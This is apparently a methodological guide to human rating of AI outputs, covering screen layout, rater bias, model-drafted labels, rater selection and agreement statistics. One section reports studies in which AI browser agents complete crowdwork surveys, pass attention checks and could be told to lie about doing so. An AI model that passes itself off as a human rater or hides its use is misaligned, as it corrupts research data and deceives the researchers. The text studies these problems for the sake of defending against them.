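- **Language skill.** Some students had trouble with the English, which is a matter of recruitment.

The researchers inferred these causes from the sentences and labels, so some are guesses. Asking pilot raters to write a one-line reason for each label would give better evidence. Raters should stop discussing labels when the main round begins, because five labels given after a discussion are not independent.

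### Several questions on one screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment on layout in late 2022 (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets. Each tweet received three labels per version.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
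| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout changed both rates by about seven points, more than the five-point gap between assistants A and B. The single screen gave the lowest rate on both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. The single screen also asked raters to tick whatever applied instead of answering about each quality in turn, so the number of screens may not fully explain the difference.

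Question order had a less predictable effect. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the new experiment, the same change made a difference of only 1.4 points.

A follow-up paper, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much the choice of layout adds to the uncertainty of a reported rate. The standard deviation of the rate across the five versions was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Including this variation made the variance 13 to 15 times as large as sampling alone would suggest, so the usual standard error was too small by a factor of nearly four. Labelling more tweets in the same layout would not have reduced the variation between layouts. A team also cannot test layouts on a language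 model instead of on people, because putting both questions together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7.

One reason to separate questions is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences their answers about specific qualities. The size of this effect is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a measure of halo among trained essay markers that ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 with a statistical model fitted to human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 for the same markers with the model fitted to human and machine scores together.

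Separate screens reduce the chance that one answer affects another, but they take more clicks, and no layout is known to give the true pass rate. It is more dependable to use one layout for every model and describe it in the results. Models A and B can then be compared fairly as long as the layout affects both equally. If the absolute pass rate matters, the team should run part of the study in a second layout and report both figures.

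Long sessions also cause problems. When Kern and colleagues' raters went through their tweets twice, judging a different quality each time, each quality received fewer positive labels when it came second, possibly because of fatigue. Shorter sessions help, and randomizing the order of items keeps tired raters' labels from falling mostly on one model, although those labels will still be noisier. Hidden repeats show how consistent a rater is. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one rater gave a repeated item exactly the same score 54.2% of the time and came within a point 86.1% of the time.

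### Order, length and tone

The position of an output on the screen seems to have little effect on how people judge it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants ranked four models shown in random order, and each position won between 23% and 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken responses, reports a position bias of under 2% among human judges.

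Even a small bias toward the output shown first can change the result of a close comparison. Suppose A's true win rate over B is 52.5%, and being shown first adds three percentage points while being shown second subtracts three. If A always comes first, it scores 55.5%. Random order removes the bias on average, but in 100 comparisons A might come first 60 times and score 53.1%. Showing each model first in exactly half of the comparisons avoids this imbalance, although it does not make any single label more accurate.

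Length has a larger effect. Human judges in *MTalk-Bench* had a length bias of 12.9%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Among four otherwise equal replies, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen about 34% of the time instead of 25%.

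A longer reply may contain more useful detail, so these figures do not show that raters were wrong. The team can tell raters to reward length only when it adds something, ask both models for replies of the same length, or adjust for length in the analysis. When *PRISM-X* adjusted for length, the model with the shortest replies no longer did significantly worse in choices and rankings, while the model tuned to each user kept its lead. An adjustment can also unfairly penalize a thorough answer, so it is best to report results with and without it.

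Raters should see headings and lists as users will see them, not as raw symbols, and both models' outputs should appear in the same font and window. Stripping all formatting keeps it from influencing the ratings, but raters then judge the outputs in a form that no user will see.

Evidence that tone affects ratings is mixed. In *PRISM-X*, with response length held constant, each extra point of flattery on a ten-point scale went with a rise of 2.25 points out of 100 in participants' ratings. Taking clear positions instead of hedging had no effect. An automatic grader measured both traits, so these results depend on how it scored them.

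A confident tone is most likely to mislead raters when they can't tell whether an answer is true. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people formed an impression of a chatbot and then learned whether its answers were correct. Correctness accounted for about 51% of the variation in how their impressions changed, and the chatbot's confidence for 0.5%, on a measure that sets aside the other factors. This supports giving raters reliable sources and enough time to check facts, though sources can't settle every claim and a rater in a hurry may not open them.

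### Hiding where an output came from

Raters should not see model names, because their expectations affect their ratings. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) labelled comments as written by people, by AI or by both, and found that these labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than language models' judgements. People's confidence in their answers hardly changed, so asking raters how sure they are would not reveal the bias.

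Labelling the source of an output does not always change how people respond to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), almost all participants remembered a notice that they were talking to an AI, yet it changed their warmth towards the chatbot by less than 5.2 points out of 100 in either direction. Chatbot users mostly assume this already, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of showing the names of competing products.

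Hiding who or what wrote a text can damage it. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), researchers removed figures, references and appendices from research papers so that raters could not tell which ones a language model had written. They warn that this may have made some papers, especially those by people, look incomplete. For chatbot outputs, it is usually enough to remove sentences in which the model names itself, though experienced users may still recognise a model by its style.

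### Labels drafted by a model

To save time, a team may have a language model draft the labels and ask raters to correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations about vaccines and health, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama.

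The drafts saved no time. Unaided raters took 54 seconds per quote, and raters with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they also had to answer a question about how good the suggestions were. The drafts did change the labels:

| Measure | Unaided raters | Raters shown GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
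| GPT-4's score (F1, where 1 is perfect) against the raters' majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the drift. The theme of basing decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19. Raters who saw drafts felt more confident and passed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, so the researchers would not have noticed the problem from either measure. If GPT-4 had been the model under test, its score would have risen by 0.32 without any improvement in its work.

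Some of the drift may have come from raters correcting mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model found examples that raters had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Expert translators have also produced better ratings by revising existing error marks. Crowdworkers choosing among vague themes are probably easier to sway than specialists looking for definite mistakes, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists.

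To keep raters' judgments independent, *WhoSaidIt* revealed the model's label only after raters had recorded their own. The team can then calculate the metric from the original labels and check where the two sets differ to look for oversights. However, the model's label doesn't save raters work, as had been hoped, because they have already finished labeling when they see it.

### When a strict guide goes too far

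A guide can also produce agreement by replacing the raters' judgement with the designer's. For hate speech, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argued that it may be a mistake to assume that each example has one acceptable label. A rule that forces a single label would raise agreement even if the raters' own opinions still differed.

Gong and colleagues' rule for personalised advice shows how this can happen. To earn full marks, an adviser must adapt the plan to at least three kinds of information, such as the investor's holdings and cash. A rater must mark down advice that uses only one fact, even if they think that fact made it perfectly personal. On this score, the two main raters had a weighted kappa of 0.93, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. The two newcomers reached only 0.74, so some of the original agreement may have come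 from an understanding that the main raters built up during the pilots and the written guide did not fully convey. The newcomers agreed about as well as the main raters on compliance and accuracy, and better on the two scores for the simulated investors.

A strict guide helps when a platform wants to know whether outputs follow its own rules, but the team comparing A and B wants to know what the public would accept. Its guide can reasonably explain the request, supply facts and make clear whose needs count. But the instructions to ignore tone and to fail any answer that would make the person ask again reflect the team's own opinions about what makes an answer acceptable, and members of the public might disagree with both.

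The team can test whether the guide's stricter rules have changed what the score measures by asking a separate group from the public, "Is this answer acceptable to you?", about a sample of the same outputs. If system A wins under this plain question and system B wins under the guide, the rules have changed what is measured, however well the raters agree.

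## Choosing and checking raters

Who is qualified to label depends on what the metric is meant to measure, because even a good guide can't give raters knowledge they lack or make one group of people react like another. A team needs clinicians to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a drug dose is correct. To find out whether a joke is offensive, it needs people from the group the joke is about, whatever their education. Some outputs need both kinds of rater. In the tenant's deposit example, a housing lawyer can judge whether a legal deadline is right, and tenants can judge whether they could act on the answer.

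### Four kinds of rater

Raters can be crowdworkers, trained generalists, domain experts or the people who use the product. Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Trained generalists are students or professional annotators whom the team instructs and supervises.

| Raters | What they can judge | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
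| Crowdworkers | Tone, clarity and offensiveness, if they resemble the target population | Long guides, specialist facts, sustained attention |
| Trained generalists | Whether an output follows detailed rules | Specialist facts; the public's reaction, once they have learned the team's view |
| Domain experts | Correctness, dangerous omissions, professional quality | What ordinary users find clear; checks that nobody asked them to make |
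| The product's users | Whether an answer met their own need | Errors they can't recognise; those who give ratings may differ from those who don't |

Detailed instructions are of limited help to crowdworkers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* that people doing short paid tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers applied the same codebook as the researchers' own coders, but they agreed with the coders consistently less than the coders agreed with one another.

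Training doesn't guarantee agreement either. The students who labelled TED talks for Imamovic and colleagues often disagreed even after a semester of teaching that included homework and practice in pairs. The study had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the teaching helped.

Raters' own claims of expertise are a poor guide to their accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Prolific workers who said they were skilled in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for workers who made no such claim. Seven local students, whom Hartmann had picked for their good results in linguistics classes, reached 80.8%, although English was not their first language. Seven people are too few to establish that the students were better.

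Even real experts can disagree or skip checks. Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts judge 200 conversations in which a person responded to a partner's personal problem. The experts' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was typically 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations. A team that cares about citations should ask raters about them in a separate question.

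### The same outputs, judged by experts and by others

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and trained writers imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Two groups then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them: 28 writers from US creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific.

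| How the model imitated the author | Trained writers who chose the AI text for quality | General readers who chose the AI text for quality |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| After further training on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The first row gives win rates calculated from the paper's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. General readers preferred the prompted models' writing and trained writers preferred the professionals', so a team's conclusion would have depended on which group it hired. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers), but their preference for the AI text was too consistent across thousands of judgements to be chance. The trained writers had written the human excerpts themselves, and although none of them judged their own work, they may have favoured the style that their programmes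 teach.

The gap between the groups also depended on the model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion analysis that used majority votes, found that the gap shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after the further training. A team that has found cheap raters match experts should therefore check again on a small sample when the model changes.

In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 answers, written by three chatbots in response to 30 patients' questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly, but they answered different questions from the physicians, about how trustworthy, clear and easy to act on each answer was. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more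 accurate and complete tended to be those laypeople found harder to understand, so a team would want both sets of ratings.

Some of the most dangerous faults are omissions, which a layperson is unlikely to notice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) assigned questions to 15 physicians by specialty. Its rating instructions include, as an example of a fault, a chatbot that is told a child passed out during a sporting event and asks nothing that could reveal a heart problem.

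Users may prefer the worse medical advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India conversations with two chatbots, one of which, Verity, refused to prescribe medication. Participants with more education tended to prefer Verity, while those with less tended to prefer the other. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value. Their ratings are good evidence of what they would accept, but not of what is safe.

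### Checks on the raters' work

A qualification test asks candidates to label a few items before they can join. Hartmann's results are a good reason to test candidates' skill instead of asking them about it. The items should resemble the real task and have answers that nobody could reasonably dispute, because otherwise the test selects people who share the designer's opinions. A high approval rate on a platform does not replace this test. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) accepted only people with approval rates above 98% on both Prolific and MTurk, but answer quality still differed greatly between the two platforms.

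Raters next label a set of practice items, and after each one they see the right label and the reason for it. This works well for teaching rules, such as what counts as a major error. When the labels are meant to measure the public's average judgement, feedback should cover only how to use the form, because correcting raters' opinions would distort that average.

During the main task, the team can mix in hidden items with known answers. Some of these only test attention. In every set of 30 posts, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three items that told raters which label to choose, and it discarded a rater's whole set after two failures. Other items test whether raters do the work properly. Each of Hartmann's raters saw 48 comments, four of which made sense only to someone who opened the original discussion.

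A few hidden items can't reliably separate good raters from bad ones. Hartmann excluded people who scored below chance on the four hidden comments, but someone guessing among the three options would still pass 41% of the time. With ten yes/no items and a pass mark of eight, a guesser would pass about 5% of the time, and a careful rater who gets 90% of such items right would fail about 7% of the time.

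The answer key can also be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed answers counted as errors by two models and found that the human label was wrong in 10 of 35 cases for one model and 13 of 31 for the other. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many raters labeled it differently. If several otherwise reliable raters miss the same hidden item, the team should check the key before blaming the raters.

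Repeating items tests whether a rater is consistent and doesn't require an answer key. It can't expose a rater who presses "acceptable" every time, since that rater is perfectly consistent, but hidden items that should be rated unacceptable will.

Timing raters catches those who click without reading. The minimum time should depend on the length of the output. Six seconds was enough for the undergraduates who compared short answers with a key, but nobody can read a 400-word reply in that time. The safest minimum is based on the times of the fastest careful raters in the pilot.

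The last check is to review raters whose labels differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose each of 40 raters labels 50 randomly assigned outputs, and the overall pass rate is 80%. The standard error of one rater's pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so about two of the 40 would be more than 11 points from the average by chance. An unusual pass rate is a reason to read some of that rater's labels, but not to delete them.

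Strict selection can also look more effective than it is. Hartmann removed the people who had failed the hidden comments and kept the better half of the rest, whose average accuracy was 78.5%. Some of them had probably been lucky on those comments and would do worse on new ones. A majority vote among all 48 students and self-declared experts, including the careless ones, was right on 86.2% of the comments.

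### How filtering can remove an honest minority

Many teams drop raters who often disagree with the majority. In doing so, they assume the majority is right, which makes sense for questions with a correct answer but not for questions about people's reactions.

Suppose 100 raters label the same outputs from an assistant, and half of the outputs contain jokes about a religion. Seventy raters accept everything. The other 30 belong to that religion, and they reject the jokes and accept the rest. The average pass rate is 85%. Each of the 30 agrees with the majority on only half of the outputs, the same rate as someone clicking at random. If the team drops every rater below 60% agreement, it removes all 30. The pass rate then rises to 100%, and the data look better because the remaining raters agree perfectly.

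You can distinguish the two kinds of rater by showing them some items twice. The 30 would reject the same jokes again, while a random clicker would repeat a label only half the time. The 30 would also pass any hidden item whose text states which label to choose.

Carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement between crowdworkers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers disagreed more on the texts that the researchers' coders had also disagreed on. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes the same point about specialists, and treats their disagreement as something evaluators should study rather than remove as error. A team should therefore exclude raters only on evidence that they didn't do the task, under rules it set before seeing the scores.

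### Raters who hand the work to a language model

If raters paste outputs into a chatbot and copy its verdict, the team is using an automatic judge without knowing it. Suppose human raters would pass 80% of assistant A's outputs and 75% of assistant B's. If 40% of the labels instead come from a chatbot that passes everything, the pass rates rise to 88% and 85%, and the gap between the assistants shrinks from five points to three.

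Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. More recent figures differ widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use by 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants, mainly because people had copied the questions and pasted in long answers, or admitted using AI. These signs don't prove AI use, but a few wrong guesses could not explain such a large gap.

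Both figures are for written answers. A label usually takes one click, so a rater saves less effort by asking a chatbot, and nobody has a good estimate of how often raters do so. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), although leading chatbots answered it correctly. These suspected users had probably clicked an answer themselves without much thought. AI agents that operate a web browser could change this, because they can complete the whole form.

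Attention checks still catch careless people, but they no longer show that a rater is human. In tests reported in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), AI agents passed the embedded checks in every run. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Westwood with near-perfect pass rates. Speed is not a reliable sign of AI use either. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant.

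The defences that remain are partial:

- Asking people not to use AI costs nothing. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero after such a request, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. The request also put off some browser agents that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Claude refused the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed it in 7 of 30.
- Asking afterwards whether people used AI is also worthwhile. The agents that finished a survey nearly always admitted it, though users could instruct them to lie and newer agents may behave differently.
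- Recording when people copy and paste is more useful than preventing it. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.
- A written reason for a few of the labels gives the team something to inspect. People can often recognise AI text, but not reliably enough to justify accusing a rater on style alone.
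- Supervised sessions, or a small group of raters whom the team knows, offer the most protection. They are slower to arrange and may not represent the public.

Even researchers who expect AI-written answers often don't know what to do about them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Of these 44, 57% excluded the suspect answers and 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest comparing the results before and after filtering to see whether the conclusion depends on the suspect answers.

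### What papers report about their raters

Readers can judge few of these choices unless the paper describes them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. A language model extracted the details. On a test set, it matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

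Most papers report how they recruited raters (90.4% of tasks), the raters' level of expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). Far fewer give the information that readers need to judge the labels: the guidelines (34.1%), the raters' language proficiency (24.0%) and any training they received (18.7%).

| Share of tasks that report | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 13% | 21% |
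| Whether the work was paid or unpaid | 37% | 63% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18% | 32% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |

The agreement figures come from the audit's task counts and include some tasks with a single rater, where agreement can't be measured. Reporting has improved on most points, but fewer papers now state how many people labelled each item, which is one of the easiest details to report. Reporting was already improving before the main language-processing conferences introduced a checklist covering such details in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

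Papers that evaluate models leave out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that create datasets, and the gap persisted throughout the period. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that some also fail to mention that the raters were the authors, who may want a particular system to win. When a paper doesn't mention a step, readers can't tell whether the team skipped it or just didn't report it.

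The audit recommends reporting most of the following for every labelling task. The details about exclusions and AI use are just as important now.

- Where the raters came from, and whether any were authors or colleagues
- The number of raters, the number of items and the number of raters per item
- Their expertise and language proficiency, and how the team verified them
- For subjective questions, relevant background such as age, gender and nationality, if raters agree to share it
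- The training they received and the full guide
- Their pay, as an hourly rate
- The measure of agreement and its value
- Each quality check, its pass mark, and how many raters and labels it removed
- The rules on using AI, how the team looked for violations, and the score with and without suspect labels

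## Measuring agreement between raters

Several statistics summarise how often raters give the same labels to the same items, and a set of labels can look reliable under one statistic and poor under another. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that their values are not always comparable because they are based on different assumptions about what agreement means.

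### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| First rater rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 65 + 15 = 80 outputs, so raw agreement is 80%. But both raters accept most outputs, and they would often match even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

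κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater gave out labels at random, at the same rates as before. The raters would both accept an output 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the time and both reject one 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time, so pₑ is 0.62. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47, a little under half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

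The other common measures accept different kinds of labels and define chance differently:

| Measure | Labels it needs | Formula | What it treats as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories, from two or more raters | Share of pairs of labels that match | Nothing |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, from the same two raters on every item | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Random labelling at each rater's own rates |
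| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, with the same number of labels on every item | The same, with pₒ averaged over items | Random labelling at the rates of all raters together |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, with gaps allowed | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Pairs of labels drawn at random from the whole dataset |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numbers, with at least two per item | σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) | No chance term; variation within an item counts as error |

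For Fleiss' kappa, agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs that give the same label. If two of three raters accept an output, one of the three pairs matches, so that item scores 1/3. Expected agreement, pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each label. In the example, the raters accept 75% of the time overall, so pₑ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.467, compared with 0.474 for Cohen's kappa. The raters can differ from item to item, which suits crowdwork.

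Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average distance between two labels on the same item and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels picked from anywhere in the data. For categories, the distance is 0 or 1. For ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1 and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. When two raters label every item, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa. James describes them as equivalent in this case, but they can differ because alpha pools the raters' labels. In the example, alpha is 0.469.

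The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The choice between its versions matters if some raters are stricter than others. If one rater scores every output exactly a point below the other, a "consistency" ICC is 1, but an "absolute agreement" ICC is lower. Consistency is enough when the same people rate both of the assistants being compared, because their strictness affects both equally. If different people rate each assistant, the team needs absolute agreement.

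### When one label is rare

Kappa gives odd results when nearly all items deserve the same label, as is usual in safety testing. In both cases below, two raters agree on 90 of 100 outputs.

| | Half the outputs harmful | Few outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 89 |
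| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the second case each rater calls 94% of outputs harmless, so they would agree 88.7% of the time by chance (0.94² + 0.06²) and can exceed that by at most 11.3 percentage points. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) cites their work to explain why some automatic judges of coding agents had kappas just below zero on rare violations.

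In real data, the effect can make kappa rank results in the opposite order to raw agreement. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, had people label 1,440 responses in three ways. Raters agreed on 85.8% of the safety labels (a kappa of 0.71), 90.8% of the refusal labels (0.67) and 98.1% of the labels for the variety of Arabic (0.42). Almost all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly zero on some samples because one of the two raters had used the same label throughout. In that case, raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, however often the raters match.

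Rating scales have the same problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their averaged scores were within a point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. The raters scored everything as fairly good, so there was little variation for them to agree on.

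Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of one label, so it shrinks as that label becomes rarer. AC1 is 0.80 in the balanced case and 0.89 in the rare one. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, report a similar gap between kappa and AC1 from a study of search results. For one question, only 11.8% of the answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.41 while AC1 was 0.85.

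AC1 can be high even when raters seldom agree on a rare label. In the example where "harmful" is rare, AC1 is 0.89, yet the two raters gave 12 "harmful" labels between them and only two of those matched. That should alarm anyone who wants to know which outputs are harmful. Reporting agreement separately for each label is more informative: 2/12 = 17% for "harmful" and 178/188 = 95% for "harmless". These shares are F1 scores, and their average, 0.56, is the macro-F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 as its main measure because the models' answers met fewer criteria than they missed. Random labelling scores about 0.5 on macro-F1, not 0. When one rater uses each label as often as the other does, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so it has the same difficulty with rare labels as kappa, but its values look better.

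The safest practice is to publish the table of counts, from which readers can calculate any of these figures.

### Why fixed cut-offs don't work

A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and "fair to good" on another from 1999. An alpha of 0.70 supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule, which requires at least 0.80 for firmer ones. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists these boundaries and calls them arbitrary, with no theoretical foundation.

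Fixed kappa thresholds are still in use. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, uses a metric in decisions only if kappa is at least 0.6; otherwise, the team revises the rubric. To reach 0.6, raters need 80% raw agreement if half the outputs are harmful, but 95.5% if only 6% are. A perfectly clear rubric could therefore miss the threshold because few outputs are harmful, and revising it would not help.

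The estimate of kappa is also uncertain. Its standard error is approximately √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / N) / (1 − pₑ). In the first example, where kappa is 0.47 from 100 outputs, the standard error is 0.105. The 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.68, which is "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the labels will be used. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a research manual, reports that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8, and suggests the stricter ones where definitions leave no room for judgement and mistakes could cause substantial harm. A team that averages many labels can tolerate far more disagreement than a platform that removes posts based on a single label, which has to be right.

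### One label or the average of several

All the measures so far describe single labels. Averaging K labels per item shrinks only the within-item variance, so the mean is more reliable than one label. The Spearman-Brown formula gives its reliability:

R = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one label. The average correlation between pairs of raters is a reasonable estimate of r. If it is 0.2, which looks hopeless, the mean of 16 labels has a reliability of 16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

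| Average correlation between two raters | Labels per item for a reliability of 0.8 | Labels per item for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

The formula was accurate in at least one recent study. Schmidt and colleagues had people with degrees in the relevant subjects grade documents from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single grade was 0.57, below Krippendorff's minimum even for tentative conclusions. The formula predicts 0.80 for the mean of three grades, which matches the measured ICC.

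Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, suggest collecting ratings from 12 people, measuring the reliability of their average and then using the formula to work out how many more are needed. They study ratings of words, such as how familiar a word is, but the method also applies to ratings of model outputs. In their worked example, 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, and they calculate that about 19 raters would reach 0.8, but the correct number is 32.

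Spearman-Brown assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it takes no account of a bias they share.

### The ceiling on automatic scores

Evaluators often check an automatic judge by correlating its scores with average human ratings. Even a flawless judge would fall short of 1, because the human average still contains some noise that nothing can predict. The highest correlation to expect is

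√(reliability of the human average × reliability of the automatic score).

If the human average has a reliability of 0.8 and the automatic score is perfectly steady, the ceiling on their correlation is √0.8, or 0.89. If the automatic score has a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling drops to 0.85. For a perfectly steady score compared with a single rater whose reliability is 0.2, the ceiling is only 0.45, so an automatic score can look poor merely because the team compared it with one person. A correlation measured on a small sample may exceed the ceiling by chance.

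Two human panels that each have a reliability of 0.8 should correlate at √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, which is below the ceiling for an automatic score of √0.8, or about 0.89. An automatic score can therefore match one panel's average better than a second panel would and still have room to improve. Schmidt and colleagues' automatic score correlated at 0.79 with their panel's average grades, and they estimate that a second panel would have reached 0.77. That estimate implies a ceiling of √0.77, or about 0.88.

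### How often experts agree

Recent benchmarks report very different levels of agreement, partly because their raters answer such different questions. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of human experts. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, physicians decided whether answers met given criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed those labels. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), trained clinical reviewers described chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support.

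| Source | What the raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
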